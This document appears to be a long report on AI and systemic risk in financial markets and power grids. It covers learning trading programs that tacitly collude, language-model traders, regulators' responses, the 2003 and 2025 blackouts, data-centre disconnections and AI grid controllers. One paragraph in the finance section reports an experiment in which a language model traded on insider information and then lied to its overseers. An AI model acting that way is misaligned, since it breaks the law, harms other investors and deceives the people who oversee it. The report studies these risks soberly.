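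Her assessment is eight months old, and regulators have poor data. In October 2025 the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators for the G20 countries, warned that regulators were at an "early stage" in tracking AI, according to Insurance Journal's *AI's Growth Leaves Financial Regulators Struggling to Catch Up* (2025). The Board found correlations in markets and dependence on outside suppliers particularly hard to monitor. Outsiders can therefore rarely check a vendor's claim that its agents trade autonomously for large clients.

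### An artificial market with two informed traders

Dou and colleagues built a simulated market to see whether learning programs would compete. Each round has its own asset, which pays out its true value at the end of the round, much like an option on its last day. Two informed traders, representing hedge funds with very good forecasts, know that value in advance. A noise trader buys or sells random amounts, and a group of investors who ignore news buy more whenever the price is below its long-run average. A market maker sees only the total of the informed and random orders, sets a price, and takes the other side of any unmatched orders.

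An informed trader who knows that the asset is worth more than its average wants to buy. But a larger order pushes the price up towards the true value, which cuts both informed traders' profit per unit. The numbers below are calculated from the model's formulas, in units chosen so that each unit ordered raises the price by 1. In this example, the asset is worth 12 more than its average and the random orders are zero.

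| First trader orders | Second trader orders | Price rises by | First trader's profit | Second trader's profit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 16 |
| 3 | 3 | 6 | 18 | 18 |
| 4 | 3 | 7 | 20 | 15 |

If both order 4, neither can gain by changing its order alone, so this is the competitive result. A cartel would have them order 3 each. Without an agreement, the traders would find it hard to keep ordering 3, because a trader whose rival orders 3 can earn 20 by ordering 4.

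### One round of learning

Dou and colleagues then replaced the two informed traders with programs that use Q-learning, a simple and long-established kind of reinforcement learning. Each program keeps a table with a score for every order size in every situation, defined by the last price, the last asset's value and the current asset's value. With 31 price levels, 10 possible values for each asset and 15 order sizes, the table has 46,500 entries. The programs cannot see each other's orders and have no information about who else is trading or how the market produces their profits.

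One round goes like this:

1. The program looks up the current situation in its table.
2. It picks the order size with the highest score, or occasionally a random one, to keep testing alternatives.
3. The market maker sets the price, and the program records its profit or loss.
4. The next situation appears, and the program looks up the best score available there.
5. The program updates the score of the order it has just used and leaves all the others alone.

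The update is

new score = 0.99 × old score + 0.01 × (profit + 0.95 × best next score)

If the old score is 1,000, the profit is 60 and the best next score is also 1,000, the new score is 1,000.1. Because of the last term, an order's score reflects the situation it leads to as well as its immediate profit.

At first the programs make nearly all their choices at random, and the random share then shrinks towards zero. By the end, each program has tried every order size more than a million times through random choices alone. The researchers ran each simulation until neither program had changed its strategy for a million rounds in a row, which took between 20 million and 50 billion rounds. They repeated every experiment 1,000 times.

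### Two ways of learning to hold back

In a market with little random trading, the programs' profits ended up about three quarters of the way from the competitive level to the cartel level, or roughly 10 per cent above the competitive level. In the table above, that would be about 17.5 each instead of 16.

They reached this outcome by learning a strategy that works like a threat. Large orders score well early on, when the opponent is choosing at random. Once both programs favour large orders, prices move close to the true value, profits shrink and the scores for large orders fall. Eventually small orders score higher after rounds in which the price moved only moderately. Small orders also keep price moves moderate, so these conditions recur and the scores for small orders rise further. After a big price move, large orders still score best. A program that places a large order for extra profit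 therefore moves the price and sets off a spell of aggressive trading that costs both programs money. Economists described this pattern, known as a price-trigger strategy, for human cartels in the 1980s.

The researchers tested the explanation by adding an unexpected order to the market. An order about 0.25 per cent the size of a program's usual order had no effect. Orders of about 2.5, 11.5 and 15 per cent all set off similar bursts of aggressive trading, which faded after about two rounds. When the researchers hid the last price from the programs, the extra profits fell to zero. This is strong evidence that the programs were using the price to deter each other from trading aggressively, at least in this market.

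With a lot of random trading, the price reveals little about what the rival did, so the threat cannot work. The programs held back anyway because of a flaw in how they learn. Suppose a program places a large buy order just as the noise trader is also buying. The price jumps, the program loses money and the order's score drops. The program then avoids that order, so no later experience corrects the score. By contrast, an order that does well by luck stays in use until its score falls to a realistic level. Large orders are more exposed to random price moves, so the programs are most likely to underrate them.

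The researchers intervened here too, forcing one program to trade more for a single round. It earned more and the other program did not retaliate, but the first still went back to its smaller order. Each program had been earning less than it could have. The researchers call the learned threat "artificial intelligence" and the learning flaw "artificial stupidity".

The threat appeared only when there was little random trading and many investors ignored the news. In the other markets tested, the flaw raised profits instead. Profits fell back towards the competitive level as the number of informed programs rose from two to nine, although in the market with little random trading the fall began only with four programs.

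### What it costs, and whether it is collusion

When informed traders act less on what they know, prices carry less information. In these simulations, prices also stayed further from the true value, and the market became less liquid. In the calm market, each program earned about 54 per round, and the investors who ignored the news together lost about 108.

This failure differs from the ones Perrow studied because nothing breaks, and a firm that tested its own program would see only healthy profits. As in the flash crash, the problem comes from how different firms' programs interact, but it develops slowly enough for people to step in if they know about it. They have little legal basis for doing so, because competition authorities look for an agreement or messages between rivals, and here there are none.

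Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, rejects the word "collusion" because the trading programs make no agreement. He has a point about the word, since the Wharton paper defines collusion by behaviour. Under its definition, traders collude when they earn more than they would under competition, even though any one of them could briefly earn still more at the others' expense. Other investors lose the same amount whether or not this is called collusion.

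It is less clear how far the result applies to real markets, where conditions would change long before a program had traded 50 billion rounds. Training in simulators partly avoids this problem, and newer methods learn faster. *Interpreting and Countering Collusion in Deep-Learning Pricing Algorithms* describes work by Frick (2026) in which a modern method reached above-competitive prices after much shorter training, though it was setting shop prices, not trading securities. Collusion that results from the learning flaw also looks fragile among competent firms, because a rival could trade more and take the profit the others were leaving. Collusion sustained by a learned threat would be more durable, because the programs would punish a rival for doing this.

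### Language models in the same position

A language model learns its habits from text, so it may behave quite differently in a market from a program that has learned from its own profits and losses. Anand and colleagues put both kinds in the same game. Each player holds shares in a mutual fund and decides whether to cash them in or stay. If too many leave, the fund fails and those who stayed lose their money.

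The Q-learning players all withdrew their money, even when the fund was so strong that none had a reason to. The cause was much the same lopsided learning that made the traders cautious. A player who stays when the fund fails gets nothing and lowers the value it assigns to staying, while leaving always brings a small, certain return. Here, though, the learning hurt the players, who would all have done better by staying.

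None of the language models left a strong fund. For funds of middling strength, where economic theory allows for either everyone staying or everyone leaving, copies of the same model with the same instructions made different choices. The researchers used another language model to analyse the copies' written reasoning and found that they had formed different beliefs about what the others would do. The copies agreed more when each had its own slightly inaccurate information about the fund, which gave them something to base a decision on.

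Copies of one model therefore do not always act alike, though they may still be more alike than people are. *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) describes an experiment with a type of market where human players tend to produce a bubble and then a crash. According to the survey *Integrating Large Language Models in Financial Investments and Market Analysis* (2025), each single-model market had 20 copies of one language model, all with the same prompt and no knowledge of who else was trading. Other markets mixed several models. Prices mostly stayed close to the asset's true value, and the researchers found that the traders' final wealth varied less than it does among people.

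In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Hansen and Lee (2025) tested whether language models herd, which means ignoring their own information to follow the market. They took an experiment that other researchers had run on finance professionals and repeated it with language models, which made more rational decisions than the professionals had.

These results are consistent with each other if copies of a model agree when a question has a clear answer and give different answers when it has none. Regulators fear a third situation, in which every copy reaches the same wrong answer. A laboratory market is a poor test for this if players can work out the asset's true value from the rules.

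A model with both a profit target and the power to trade may also break the law to meet that target. Danielsson and Uthemann (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and financial crises*, describe an experiment by Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn in which a language model was told to obey securities law and maximise profits. When it received private information, the model traded on it illegally and then lied to its overseers. The model is old by now, but any trading agent will face the same conflict between the two instructions.

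### Many firms and few models

Correlated failure can also distort prices. A market can turn mediocre individual judgements into good prices, but *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) points out that programs with similar training data or the same underlying model may share their errors. Suppose 100 programs forecast a price, each with the same typical error. If the errors are independent, the typical error of the average forecast is a tenth of a single program's. If the errors of any two programs have a correlation of just 0.1, it is a third, and adding another 9,900 programs barely reduces it.

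Danielsson and Uthemann call the result a "risk monoculture". It can develop even if banks use different models, because they buy data from the same few vendors, such as Bloomberg and S&P Global, must meet the same regulations, and tend to copy whatever design works best. Smaller institutions that cannot afford to build their own systems buy them from a few suppliers. The Financial Stability Board's *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) found that global technology companies were gaining control of more parts of the AI supply chain.

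Danielsson and Uthemann also have a formal model of a crisis. Investors choose between running, for instance by selling or withdrawing money, and staying. The system's resilience is the share of investors whose flight it can survive. A run happens when resilience is below a critical level,

θ* = (c/b) × [(1 − μ)p + μ]

Here c is the cost of staying, b is the payoff from staying if there is no crisis, and μ is the share of investors that are AI systems. Human investors who try to withdraw in time succeed with probability p, while AI systems always succeed.

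If c/b is 0.5 and p is 0.6, the critical level is 0.3 with no AI, 0.4 if half the investors are AI systems, and 0.5 if all of them are. A financial system that could survive 35 per cent of investors leaving is therefore safe with no AI but suffers a run if half the investors are AI systems. The critical level rises because people have more reason to leave early when others can get out faster. However, speed is the only property of AI in this formula, so a fixed program that sold just as fast would have the same effect.

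In their model, accurate information prevents needless selling when the system is sound, but when the system is weak, it lets everyone see the weakness at once and pull out. They expect calmer ordinary days but a greater risk of extreme events, with crises that might take minutes or hours instead of days or weeks. They add that managers will come to trust AI on routine decisions, for which data is plentiful, and will then depend on it in a crisis unlike anything in the data.

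The opposing view is that learning programs will mostly steady markets. Danielsson and Uthemann acknowledge that algorithmic trading has generally made markets more liquid in normal conditions, and a more capable program could keep quoting prices when a simple one would have to withdraw. The language-model experiments suggest fewer bubbles. Variety among the programs would also help. In Anand and colleagues' game, players that all used Q-learning emptied a sound fund, but a mix of Q-learning players and language models would presumably have emptied only part of it.

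Strong evidence supports this view for ordinary days, and the pessimists largely agree with it. The two sides disagree about rare, turbulent days, for which there is almost no evidence from real markets. A few calm years would not settle the disagreement, because both sides expect them.

In *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025), the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for risks to the financial system as a whole, names trading as one of its four areas of concern about AI. The others are the use of AI in banks' and insurers' core decisions, reliance on AI suppliers, and cyberattacks. Trading may not be the most urgent of the four. In its half-yearly assessment in July 2026, the Bank stressed heavy investor bets on AI and banks' growing exposure to cyberattacks, according to Milliken and Seers's *Bank of England sees growing risks to financial stability from AI*.

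### Stress tests, suppliers and stop functions

In January 2026 the Treasury Committee called for AI-specific stress tests and wanted the Treasury to bring the major AI and cloud companies under financial supervision by the end of the year. The committee accused the Bank of a "wait and see" approach, which Breeden denied in her April letter. She agreed that stress tests are useful, but described AI scenarios within the Bank's broader programme instead of committing to a separate test. The Bank is also working with foreign counterparts to simulate when trading agents would herd and whether giving them different goals would prevent it.

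The Treasury has designated the first four suppliers for financial regulators to oversee. The FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026) names them as units of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, under supervision since 13 July. An outage at a cloud provider had disrupted many financial firms the previous October. The regime deals with services that fail or stop, but a shared model can run without interruption and still lead all its users to sell on the same morning.

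Breeden went further in *Agents of change*, a speech on 30 June 2026. She said that existing rules were not written with autonomous agents in mind, and that having a human in the loop for everything an agent does was "unlikely to be realistic", as quoted in a report carried by Euronext. The Bank was considering, but had not adopted, market-wide circuit breakers or kill switches for use if faulty AI models threatened stability. This was a notable change for a regulator that had long said its existing rules were enough. The EU's AI Act does not list trading as a high-risk use.

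Some remedies could backfire. Limiting what trading programs can remember might prevent the learned threat in the Dou experiments, which depended on remembering the last price. But Dou and colleagues warn that simpler programs would also learn worse, which could make the learning flaw more common. Trading halts could also backfire, because a program that learns could come to anticipate them, as Chinese investors did in 2016.

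Danielsson and Uthemann make the most ambitious proposals. They want central banks to commit in advance to emergency lending that starts automatically when prices fall by a set amount, because officials who meet to discuss each case may be too slow. This could stop a panic before it starts, but it would take people out of one of a central bank's most important decisions, and traders might take bigger risks if they could count on the lending.

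They also want regulators to run their own AI systems with direct links to those of the banks. A regulator's system would ask each bank's system how it would react to a planned intervention, add up the answers, send back the result and ask again. This would be much faster than today's exercises, which can take months. But it would also give every bank's system the same accurate news at the same moment, which, in the authors' own model, makes it easier for investors to run at the same time.

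## The blackouts of 2003 in North America and 2025 in Spain and Portugal

Operators cannot pause a power grid the way a stock exchange can halt trading. On 14 August 2003, a blackout cut off about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. On 28 April 2025, another cut off all of mainland Spain and Portugal. AI played no part in either. Investigators reconstructed both almost second by second, and their reconstructions show how long people had to act and what the automatic equipment did in the meantime.

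### How a grid stays up

All the large generators on a grid turn in step. In Europe they produce a current that alternates 50 times a second (50 hertz, or Hz), and in North America 60 times. The generators slow down and the frequency drops when demand exceeds supply, and the frequency rises when supply exceeds demand. A large deviation in either direction can make turbines vibrate enough to damage their blades.

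Voltage has to stay within a range too. If it falls too low, it can collapse, and if it rises too high, electricity can jump across insulation. Operators control it mainly through reactive power, which flows back and forth between equipment and the grid without doing useful work. Supplying reactive power raises the voltage nearby, and absorbing it lowers the voltage. Frequency is practically the same across a grid, but voltage differs from place to place, so operators have to correct it close to the problem.

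Protective relays measure these quantities and disconnect a line or a generator, often within a tenth of a second, when the readings look dangerous. When a line is disconnected, its power shifts immediately to the remaining lines, in proportions determined by physics rather than by anyone's instructions. Operators therefore try to run the grid so that it could survive the loss of any single line or generator. After such a loss, the American rules of 2003 gave them 30 minutes to return the grid to a state in which it could survive another.

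A standard formula gives the speed at which frequency starts to change after a sudden loss:

rate of change = (lost power × nominal frequency) / (2 × inertia constant × system size)

The inertia constant is the number of seconds for which the energy stored in the spinning machines could power the whole system. Suppose a power station producing 1 gigawatt (GW, or 1,000 megawatts) fails on a 50 Hz system of 30 GW with an inertia constant of 4 seconds. The frequency starts to fall at 1 × 50 / (2 × 4 × 30), or about 0.21 Hz per second. If nothing responded, it would reach 49 Hz, the level at which European grids start cutting off customers automatically, in about 4.8 seconds. With an inertia constant of 2 seconds, which is plausible when solar panels have replaced many spinning turbines, it would get there in about 2.4 seconds.

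Nobody could find the cause and start a replacement in that time, so the first response has to be automatic. As the frequency drops, controllers at other power stations raise their output, and if that is not enough, relays cut off blocks of customers. Human operators mostly work over longer periods, keeping enough margin for the automatic equipment to work.

### Nearly two hours in Ohio

The 2003 blackout began in northern Ohio, in the territory of the utility FirstEnergy, according to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004). The afternoon was hot but ordinary. A generator near Cleveland shut down at 13:31, which made the area more dependent on its transmission lines. Just before 15:05, the grid could still have withstood any one of more than 800 possible failures.

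At 14:14 the alarm software in FirstEnergy's control room stalled. The control system had no alarm for a failure of the alarm software, so it did not alert the operators. The server running the software failed at 14:41, and a backup took over the stalled program and failed 13 minutes later. Screens that normally refreshed within three seconds took up to 59 seconds. FirstEnergy's computer staff received automatic pages about the servers and restarted the main one by 15:08. They thought they had solved the problem and did not ask the operators whether the alarms were working.

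| Time | On the grid | In FirstEnergy's control room |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 14:27 | A major line touches a tree, disconnects and reconnects | A neighbouring utility, AEP, calls to ask about it. The operators see no sign of it |
| 15:05 | A second line touches a tree and stays off, at 44 per cent of its rated load | Nobody notices |
| 15:32 | A third line does the same, at 88 per cent | Power stations and other control centres call about odd readings. The operators think the trouble is elsewhere |
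| 15:41 | The line from 14:27 touches a tree again and stays off, at 93 per cent | An operator tells the computer staff that something is seriously wrong |
| About 15:45 | Smaller lines overload, sag and fail one after another | The shift supervisor tells his manager that they seem to be losing the system. Nobody declares an emergency |
| 16:05:57 | The last major line into northern Ohio from the south-east disconnects | It is too late to act |

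The first three lines failed because FirstEnergy had let trees grow too tall beneath them. None was carrying more than its rated load. The task force found that FirstEnergy's tree trimming was no worse than was common in the industry. A tree crew saw one of the lines touch a tree and reported it, but named the wrong line. The operator checked the line they had named, saw power flowing through it and became more confused.

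The regional coordinator, the Midwest ISO, should have noticed what FirstEnergy missed. Its main tool was a program that calculated the state of the grid every five minutes. An analyst turned off the automatic schedule to fix a fault, then forgot to turn it back on and went to lunch. Another data error kept the program from working properly again until 16:04, two minutes before the cascade.

The task force concluded that operators could have averted the blackout by deliberately cutting off 1,500 megawatts (MW) of demand around Cleveland and Akron, more than a fifth of the area's total, before 16:05:57. It says elsewhere, though, that by 15:46 even a large cut may have come too late. FirstEnergy's operators had never practised for such an emergency on a simulator, and for most of the afternoon they did not believe they were facing an emergency.

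### Seven minutes across the north-east

The relay that disconnected the line at 16:05:57 worked as its designers intended. Relays of this type divide voltage by current, and a low result normally means a short circuit. That afternoon the voltage was so low and the current so high that the result was low even without a short circuit. Relays on other lines then disconnected them for the same reason.

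For about three minutes the grid settled after each loss. Then the failures accelerated, and by 16:13 more than 508 generating units at 265 power plants had shut down. Only 29 of them shut down in the first four and a half minutes or so, and over 400 did so after the north-east had split from the rest of the eastern grid and begun to break into islands, each with its own mismatch between supply and demand. In all, customers lost 61,800 MW. Parts of the United States had no power for four days, and estimates of the American cost run from $4 billion to $10 billion.

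Automatic protection had a mixed record in those minutes. Relays kept lines and generators from serious damage, so power stations could start up again. A few long lines in Pennsylvania disconnected early and confined the blackout to the north-east. Automatic cuts removed roughly 25,000 MW of demand across the region, but many generators shut down before the cuts could restore a balance. The task force found that some generators had shut down in conditions that did not justify it, and that many generator settings had not been coordinated with the scheme for cutting demand. Most of New England kept its power because supply and demand there happened to be close enough when it broke away.

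### Twenty-four seconds in Spain

Excessive voltage caused the 2025 blackout. The *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) from ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, calls it the first blackout of its kind. Two people from unaffected grid operators led the panel of 49 experts.

Voltage in Spain began to vary noticeably at 10:30 that morning. Later the grid developed oscillations, in which power swings back and forth between regions. Spanish and French operators calmed them with an agreed procedure, but this also left some lines carrying less power. A lightly loaded line supplies reactive power, which pushes the voltage up. The voltage was still within the official limits.

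Spain had several ways to lower the voltage, but all of them fell short. One was to use shunt reactors, which are large coils that absorb reactive power. Operators had disconnected some of them when the voltage was low during the oscillations, and reconnecting them took time because staff had to switch them by hand. At 12:32 only about 58 per cent of the reactors' capacity was in use. Some conventional power stations absorbed less reactive power than they should have, and the rules set no financial penalty for this. Many wind and solar plants absorbed it in proportion to their output, regardless of the voltage, so when their output fell quickly, they absorbed less and the voltage rose.

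Spain also left little margin between its voltage limit and the level at which generators could disconnect. It allowed up to 435 kilovolts on its 400-kilovolt network, compared with 420 in Portugal, and generators could disconnect at 435 or 440, according to Meyer-Tien in *Entsoe presents final report for Iberia power outage*.

At 12:32:57, generators producing 355 MW disconnected around Granada. Another 727 MW disconnected near Badajoz at 12:33:16, and 928 MW across five provinces a second later. Each group that disconnected stopped absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rose further and more generators disconnected. This is the feedback loop from the market example, with g above 1. By 12:33:19 the peninsula's grid was losing synchronization with the rest of Europe, and at 12:33:21 its alternating-current lines to France and Morocco disconnected. No generator in Portugal had disconnected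 before 12:33:18.

Relays in both countries automatically disconnected customers as frequency fell, as they were designed to. This did not help, because the scheme was meant for a shortage of power and the underlying problem was high voltage. Disconnecting customers reduces the load on lines, which tends to raise the voltage further. Spain lost 25,638 MW of demand and Portugal 5,900 MW, which was all the power they were using, according to Digital Substation. Portugal restored power after about 12 hours and Spain after almost 16.

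Euronews (2026) reported that critics of Spain's energy policy blamed its heavy use of wind and solar power, which the government disputed. ENTSO-E's president, Damian Cortinas, said there was no single cause. In October 2025 he had said that the reliance on renewables played no role, according to The Sun Malaysia's *Iberian blackout first known caused by excessive voltage, report says*. That claim is hard to reconcile with the final report, which lists the way renewable plants handled reactive power among the causes. The critics also overstate their case, because conventional plants fell short too and ENTSO-E considers the remedies technically feasible already, though Spain's rules had not kept up with the equipment on its grid.

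### Slow people and silent alarms

Neither blackout supports a general preference for human control over automatic control. In Spain, switching the reactors by hand was too slow, and the panel recommends equipment that responds to voltage automatically. In Ohio, relays that cut demand when voltage drops might have prevented the blackout while the operators were unaware of any problem, but FirstEnergy had none in the Cleveland area.

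Both blackouts show that automatic devices can be dangerous in combination. A relay is one of the simplest controllers, and engineers can look up its settings, but nobody had worked out how thousands of these settings would interact in an emergency, as Perrow would have predicted. If learned controllers took over some of this work, engineers would face the same problem without a list of settings to check.

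The Ohio case is also relevant to AI that only gives advice. FirstEnergy's control system kept collecting accurate data almost throughout, and the operators could still open and close breakers, but they had lost the program that alerted them to problems. AI that sorts alarms or summarises the state of a grid would do the same job, and could mislead operators just as badly by leaving out one failed line. FirstEnergy should have had a simple check to detect that its program had stopped, but an omission by a program that is still running normally is much harder to detect.

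Good information from outside did not help much either. AEP called three times about the same line. The Perry nuclear plant also called three times, the last time to warn that it was close to shutting down. For over an hour, the operators gave more weight to their screens, which showed no alarms. This looks like automation bias, although the operators were not given false information but took the lack of alarms to mean that all was well.

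By the time FirstEnergy's staff understood the problem, they depended on the faulty system too much to turn it off. They discussed a full restart after 15:42 but decided against it, because it would have left the operators with even less information while lines were failing. A full restart early the next morning fixed the alarms. Hendrycks and colleagues expected this kind of dependence on AI, and FirstEnergy had it with an ageing alarm program that it had already decided to replace.

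### Data centres that disconnect together

AI also affects the grid through its demand for electricity. AI data centres use a great deal of power and can stop drawing it almost instantly. Pendleton and colleagues note that AI and the grid now depend on each other.

On the evening of 10 July 2024, a lightning arrester failed on a power line in Virginia. Automatic equipment tried to reconnect the line three times from each end, producing six short circuits in 82 seconds. Relays correctly cleared each one within 66 milliseconds. About 1,500 MW of demand still disappeared, all of it from data centres, according to the *Incident Review* by the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes the reliability standards for the continent's main grids.

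NERC learned the reason from the owners. Many data centres had a control that counted dips in voltage. After a set number, typically three within a minute, it moved the whole site to backup power until someone reconnected it by hand. The third dip came 16 seconds after the first, and about 1,260 MW of demand disconnected at that moment and stayed off the grid for hours. The rule protected each site's computers, and the grid's reconnection attempts were routine, but nobody had considered the two together. This was also a correlated failure, because many sites used similar settings. NERC does not say how much of the computing was for AI, and the controls were ordinary backup-power equipment.

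The loss did little harm. Frequency rose only to 60.047 Hz, and operators brought the voltage down by switching off equipment that was supporting it. Virginia belongs to a grid that covers most of the eastern half of North America and can absorb a shock of this size. A similar loss followed in February 2025.

A much larger one came on 22 July 2026. After a mechanical failure on another Virginia line, data centres using 2,970 MW disconnected. This raised the voltage, which caused data centres using another 1,099 MW to disconnect. The same loop occurred in Spain with generators instead of consumers, but here the second wave was about a third the size of the first. The net loss was about 3,800 MW, the largest of its kind recorded by PJM, which runs the grid from New Jersey to Illinois. PJM brought supply and demand back within limits in nine minutes. On the 30 GW system in the worked example,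 the same loss would raise the frequency by almost 0.8 Hz per second.

AI may add another problem, because the thousands of chips that train a large model work and pause together, which can make a site's demand swing rapidly. Scientists from Nvidia, Microsoft and OpenAI have warned that such swings can physically damage grid equipment, according to E&E News' *AI boom sparks rare warning of ‘significant risks’ to grid*. NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026) says that sudden drops and oscillations in demand develop within seconds, leaving little or no room to respond in real time.

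NERC has mostly given advice so far. After the 2024 event it urged grid operators to study how much demand a single fault could remove, and to account for this when setting up automatic reconnection. It issued formal recommendations in September 2025, and the replies showed that utilities generally had no adequate procedures for these risks. NERC's *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026), a stronger alert issued on 4 May, set out seven "essential actions", such as collecting the protection settings of data centres, testing sites before they connect, installing fault recorders and setting up direct lines of communication with their operators. Utilities and grid operators had to report by 3 August on what they were doing, but NERC cannot penalise them for ignoring the actions themselves.

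The alert did not go to data centres, which are not subject to NERC's standards. Utilities were in a similar position in 2003, when NERC's rules were voluntary, and the task force's first recommendation was to make them mandatory. On 16 July 2026, six days before the largest disconnection, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission ordered NERC to submit a first set of enforceable standards for these loads by 31 December. PJM says this set will not require data centres to stay connected through brief disturbances, and expects that requirement in 2027.

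## AI controllers and language-model agents in power systems

Both blackouts happened without AI, but AI systems already run some physical equipment without waiting for human approval. A well-documented early example, which went well, is the cooling of Google's data centres. The data centres turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, which pumps, chillers and cooling towers remove. In 2016 Google and its AI company DeepMind built a system that recommended cooling settings to the operators. The operators learned some new techniques from it but found the recommendations too much work to carry out. They asked whether the system could act by itself, and by August 2018 it was doing so.

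Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, describe a cycle that repeated every five minutes:

1. Readings from thousands of sensors went to neural networks in the cloud, which predicted the energy use and temperatures that would follow from different settings.
2. The software discarded settings whose effects it could not predict with confidence, and any that broke the operators' safety limits.
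3. It chose the remaining settings with the lowest predicted energy use and sent them to the data centre.
4. The local control system checked them against its own limits and put them into effect.

If the AI broke a limit, the system automatically switched to a neutral state. Operators could also take over at any time, and the plant then returned to its conventional operating rules.

At launch, Google's AI cut the energy needed to remove a given amount of heat by 12 per cent. Nine months later, with more data, the cut had grown to about 30 per cent. Google had limited the AI to a narrow range of settings, giving up some savings for safety. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) recounts that critics questioned whether an earlier 40 per cent cut, claimed for the 2016 system, could be reproduced. The same paper cites a rigorously documented 17.9 per cent cut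 in cooling costs at Google, from a method that plans ahead using a model of the plant, and energy savings of 14 to 21 per cent from reinforcement learning in a working data centre in 2025. Savings of around a sixth therefore look well supported, and larger savings look plausible.

A learned controller can manage cooling on a five-minute cycle because a poor setting wastes some energy or warms a room gradually. The older rules were also still available as a fallback, and a failure would have affected one building. A transmission grid can collapse in less than five minutes, and the failure can spread across several countries.

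### Forecasts, advice and control

The most established use of machine learning in grid operation is forecasting demand and the output of wind and solar farms. A forecast affects the grid only through the plans and reserves that people base on it, so a poor forecast usually raises costs before it threatens supply.

Advice from language models is newer and harder to measure. In *SoK*, a 2026 review from Australia's national science agency, Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues say that infrastructure operators are adopting generative AI and agents faster than methods for assuring their safety are maturing. They also warn of "shadow AI", where staff use a public chatbot for troubleshooting or even operational decisions without telling anyone. Control room staff could therefore be using AI advice that their utility never decided to introduce.

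Control appears to be by far the smallest part of AI's use in power systems, though reliable figures are hard to find. Mylonas, Foti and Varvarigos (2026) point out in *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin* that certified operators make the switching decisions in control rooms. In a July 2026 survey, *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems*, Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues describe agents as "increasingly proposed" for fields such as power systems, which suggests more research than routine use. Researchers have tested learned controllers and language-model agents mainly on simulated grids.

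### Learning to run a power network

The best-known tests of machine learning for grid control are the "Learning to Run a Power Network" competitions, held from 2019 to 2023. *Reinforcement Learning for Electricity Network Operation* (2020) reports that the French transmission operator RTE created them to draw machine-learning researchers to its problems. Contestants submitted programs that had to keep a simulated grid running while demand and generation changed and lines came close to overloading.

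In the first competition, the programs could only change how the grid was connected, by switching lines on and off or rearranging connections inside a substation. Each simulated substation has two busbars, metal bars that lines, generators and customers connect to. Moving a line from one bar to the other changes the route power takes through the grid. This costs almost nothing, whereas the usual remedy for an overloaded line is to pay some power stations to produce less and others to produce more.

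A substation with ten connections and two busbars has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible arrangements, or 512 if mirror images count as one. Ten such substations have 512¹⁰, or about 10²⁷. No operator or computer can try them all, so a program that learns which ones to try might help.

*Learning to run a power network challenge for training topology controllers* (2019) explains that the 2019 score was the total spare capacity on the lines over each run, or zero if the grid failed. That grid had only 14 substations and 20 lines. The 2020 grid had 59 lines, and in the later of that year's two competitions, programs could also adjust power stations and cut back renewable output. According to *Learning to run a Power Network Challenge* (2021), a team from the Chinese technology company Baidu won that competition with no expertise in power systems. Its neural network shortlisted actions, and an optimisation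 program chose among them.

Programs without any learning also did well. *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that second place in one part of the same competition went to a simple expert system that simulated a fixed set of 200 switching actions.

In the 2022 competition, a program that never acted scored 0, one that completed every run scored 80, and one that also had the lowest energy losses and costs scored 100. *Learning Topology Actions for Power Grid Control* (2025) reports that, on this scale, a program that took whichever action looked best at the time averaged about 38, and several more elaborate ones averaged between 37 and 42. In 2023 the best programs still failed in over 30 per cent of test scenarios, according to *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Power Network Topology Control* (2023).

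Results on the small 14-substation grid have since improved greatly. In *Learning to Run Power Networks*, Zetto, Schäfer and Huang (2026) compared controllers on runs of up to 8,064 five-minute steps, or four weeks.

| Controller | Average share of the four weeks survived |
| --- | --- |
| Basic Q-learning with a neural network | 1.1% |
| No action at all | 10.5% |
| Standard reinforcement learning, adjusting power stations | 20.7% |
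| The same method, changing connections | 40.3% |
| A heavily tuned version with hand-written rules | 91.8% |
| Look-ahead search with its original reward | 92.8% |
| Look-ahead search with a reward only for survival | 98.4% |

The two search controllers use methods from AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and Go. They act only when the load on a line nears its limit. They then simulate sequences of switching actions, running up to 250 simulations for each decision, and take the first step of a promising sequence. The best version had the simplest reward, which was for keeping the grid running. More complex rewards, meant to teach efficiency as well, mostly made learning slower or worse. Controllers learned fastest when they were given only data on how heavily each line was loaded, without voltages and other measurements.

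The lowest-scoring controller was a neural network trained to run the grid. Under its control, the grid lasted less than a ninth as long as it would have with no action. The method was old-fashioned and untuned, but the result shows that a trained controller can do worse than no controller.

The top score, 98.4 per cent, is the average share of time the grid kept running. If failures came halfway through a run on average, about three runs in a hundred would end in a blackout, or one blackout every two and a half years of operation. That estimate is a little unfair as a guide to ordinary operation, because the test scenarios are much harsher than ordinary weeks. Without intervention, the grid lasts only about three days in them. But a real transmission network has thousands of connection points, and the small grid is no longer a serious test of whether the method would scale.

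### From a typed request to a switching order

The controllers in these competitions choose from a fixed list of actions. A language-model agent can take a request in plain English, run the engineering software needed to answer it and explain the result. Jin, Kim and Kwon (2025), in *GridMind*, describe an early prototype from Argonne National Laboratory in the United States. An engineer might ask it to raise demand at one point on a standard test grid to 50 MW and see what happens. The request then goes through these steps:

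1. The language model works out which grid and which change the engineer means.
2. It writes a structured call to a tool, with the name of a function and the values to enter.
3. A conventional solver calculates the cheapest generator outputs that serve the new demand within the grid's limits.
4. Other code checks that the solver reached an answer and that the answer respects those limits.
5. The language model describes the result, taking every figure from the solver's output.

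GridMind can also disconnect each line in the simulation, one at a time, and report which losses would do the most damage. It only analyses grids and sends no commands to equipment.

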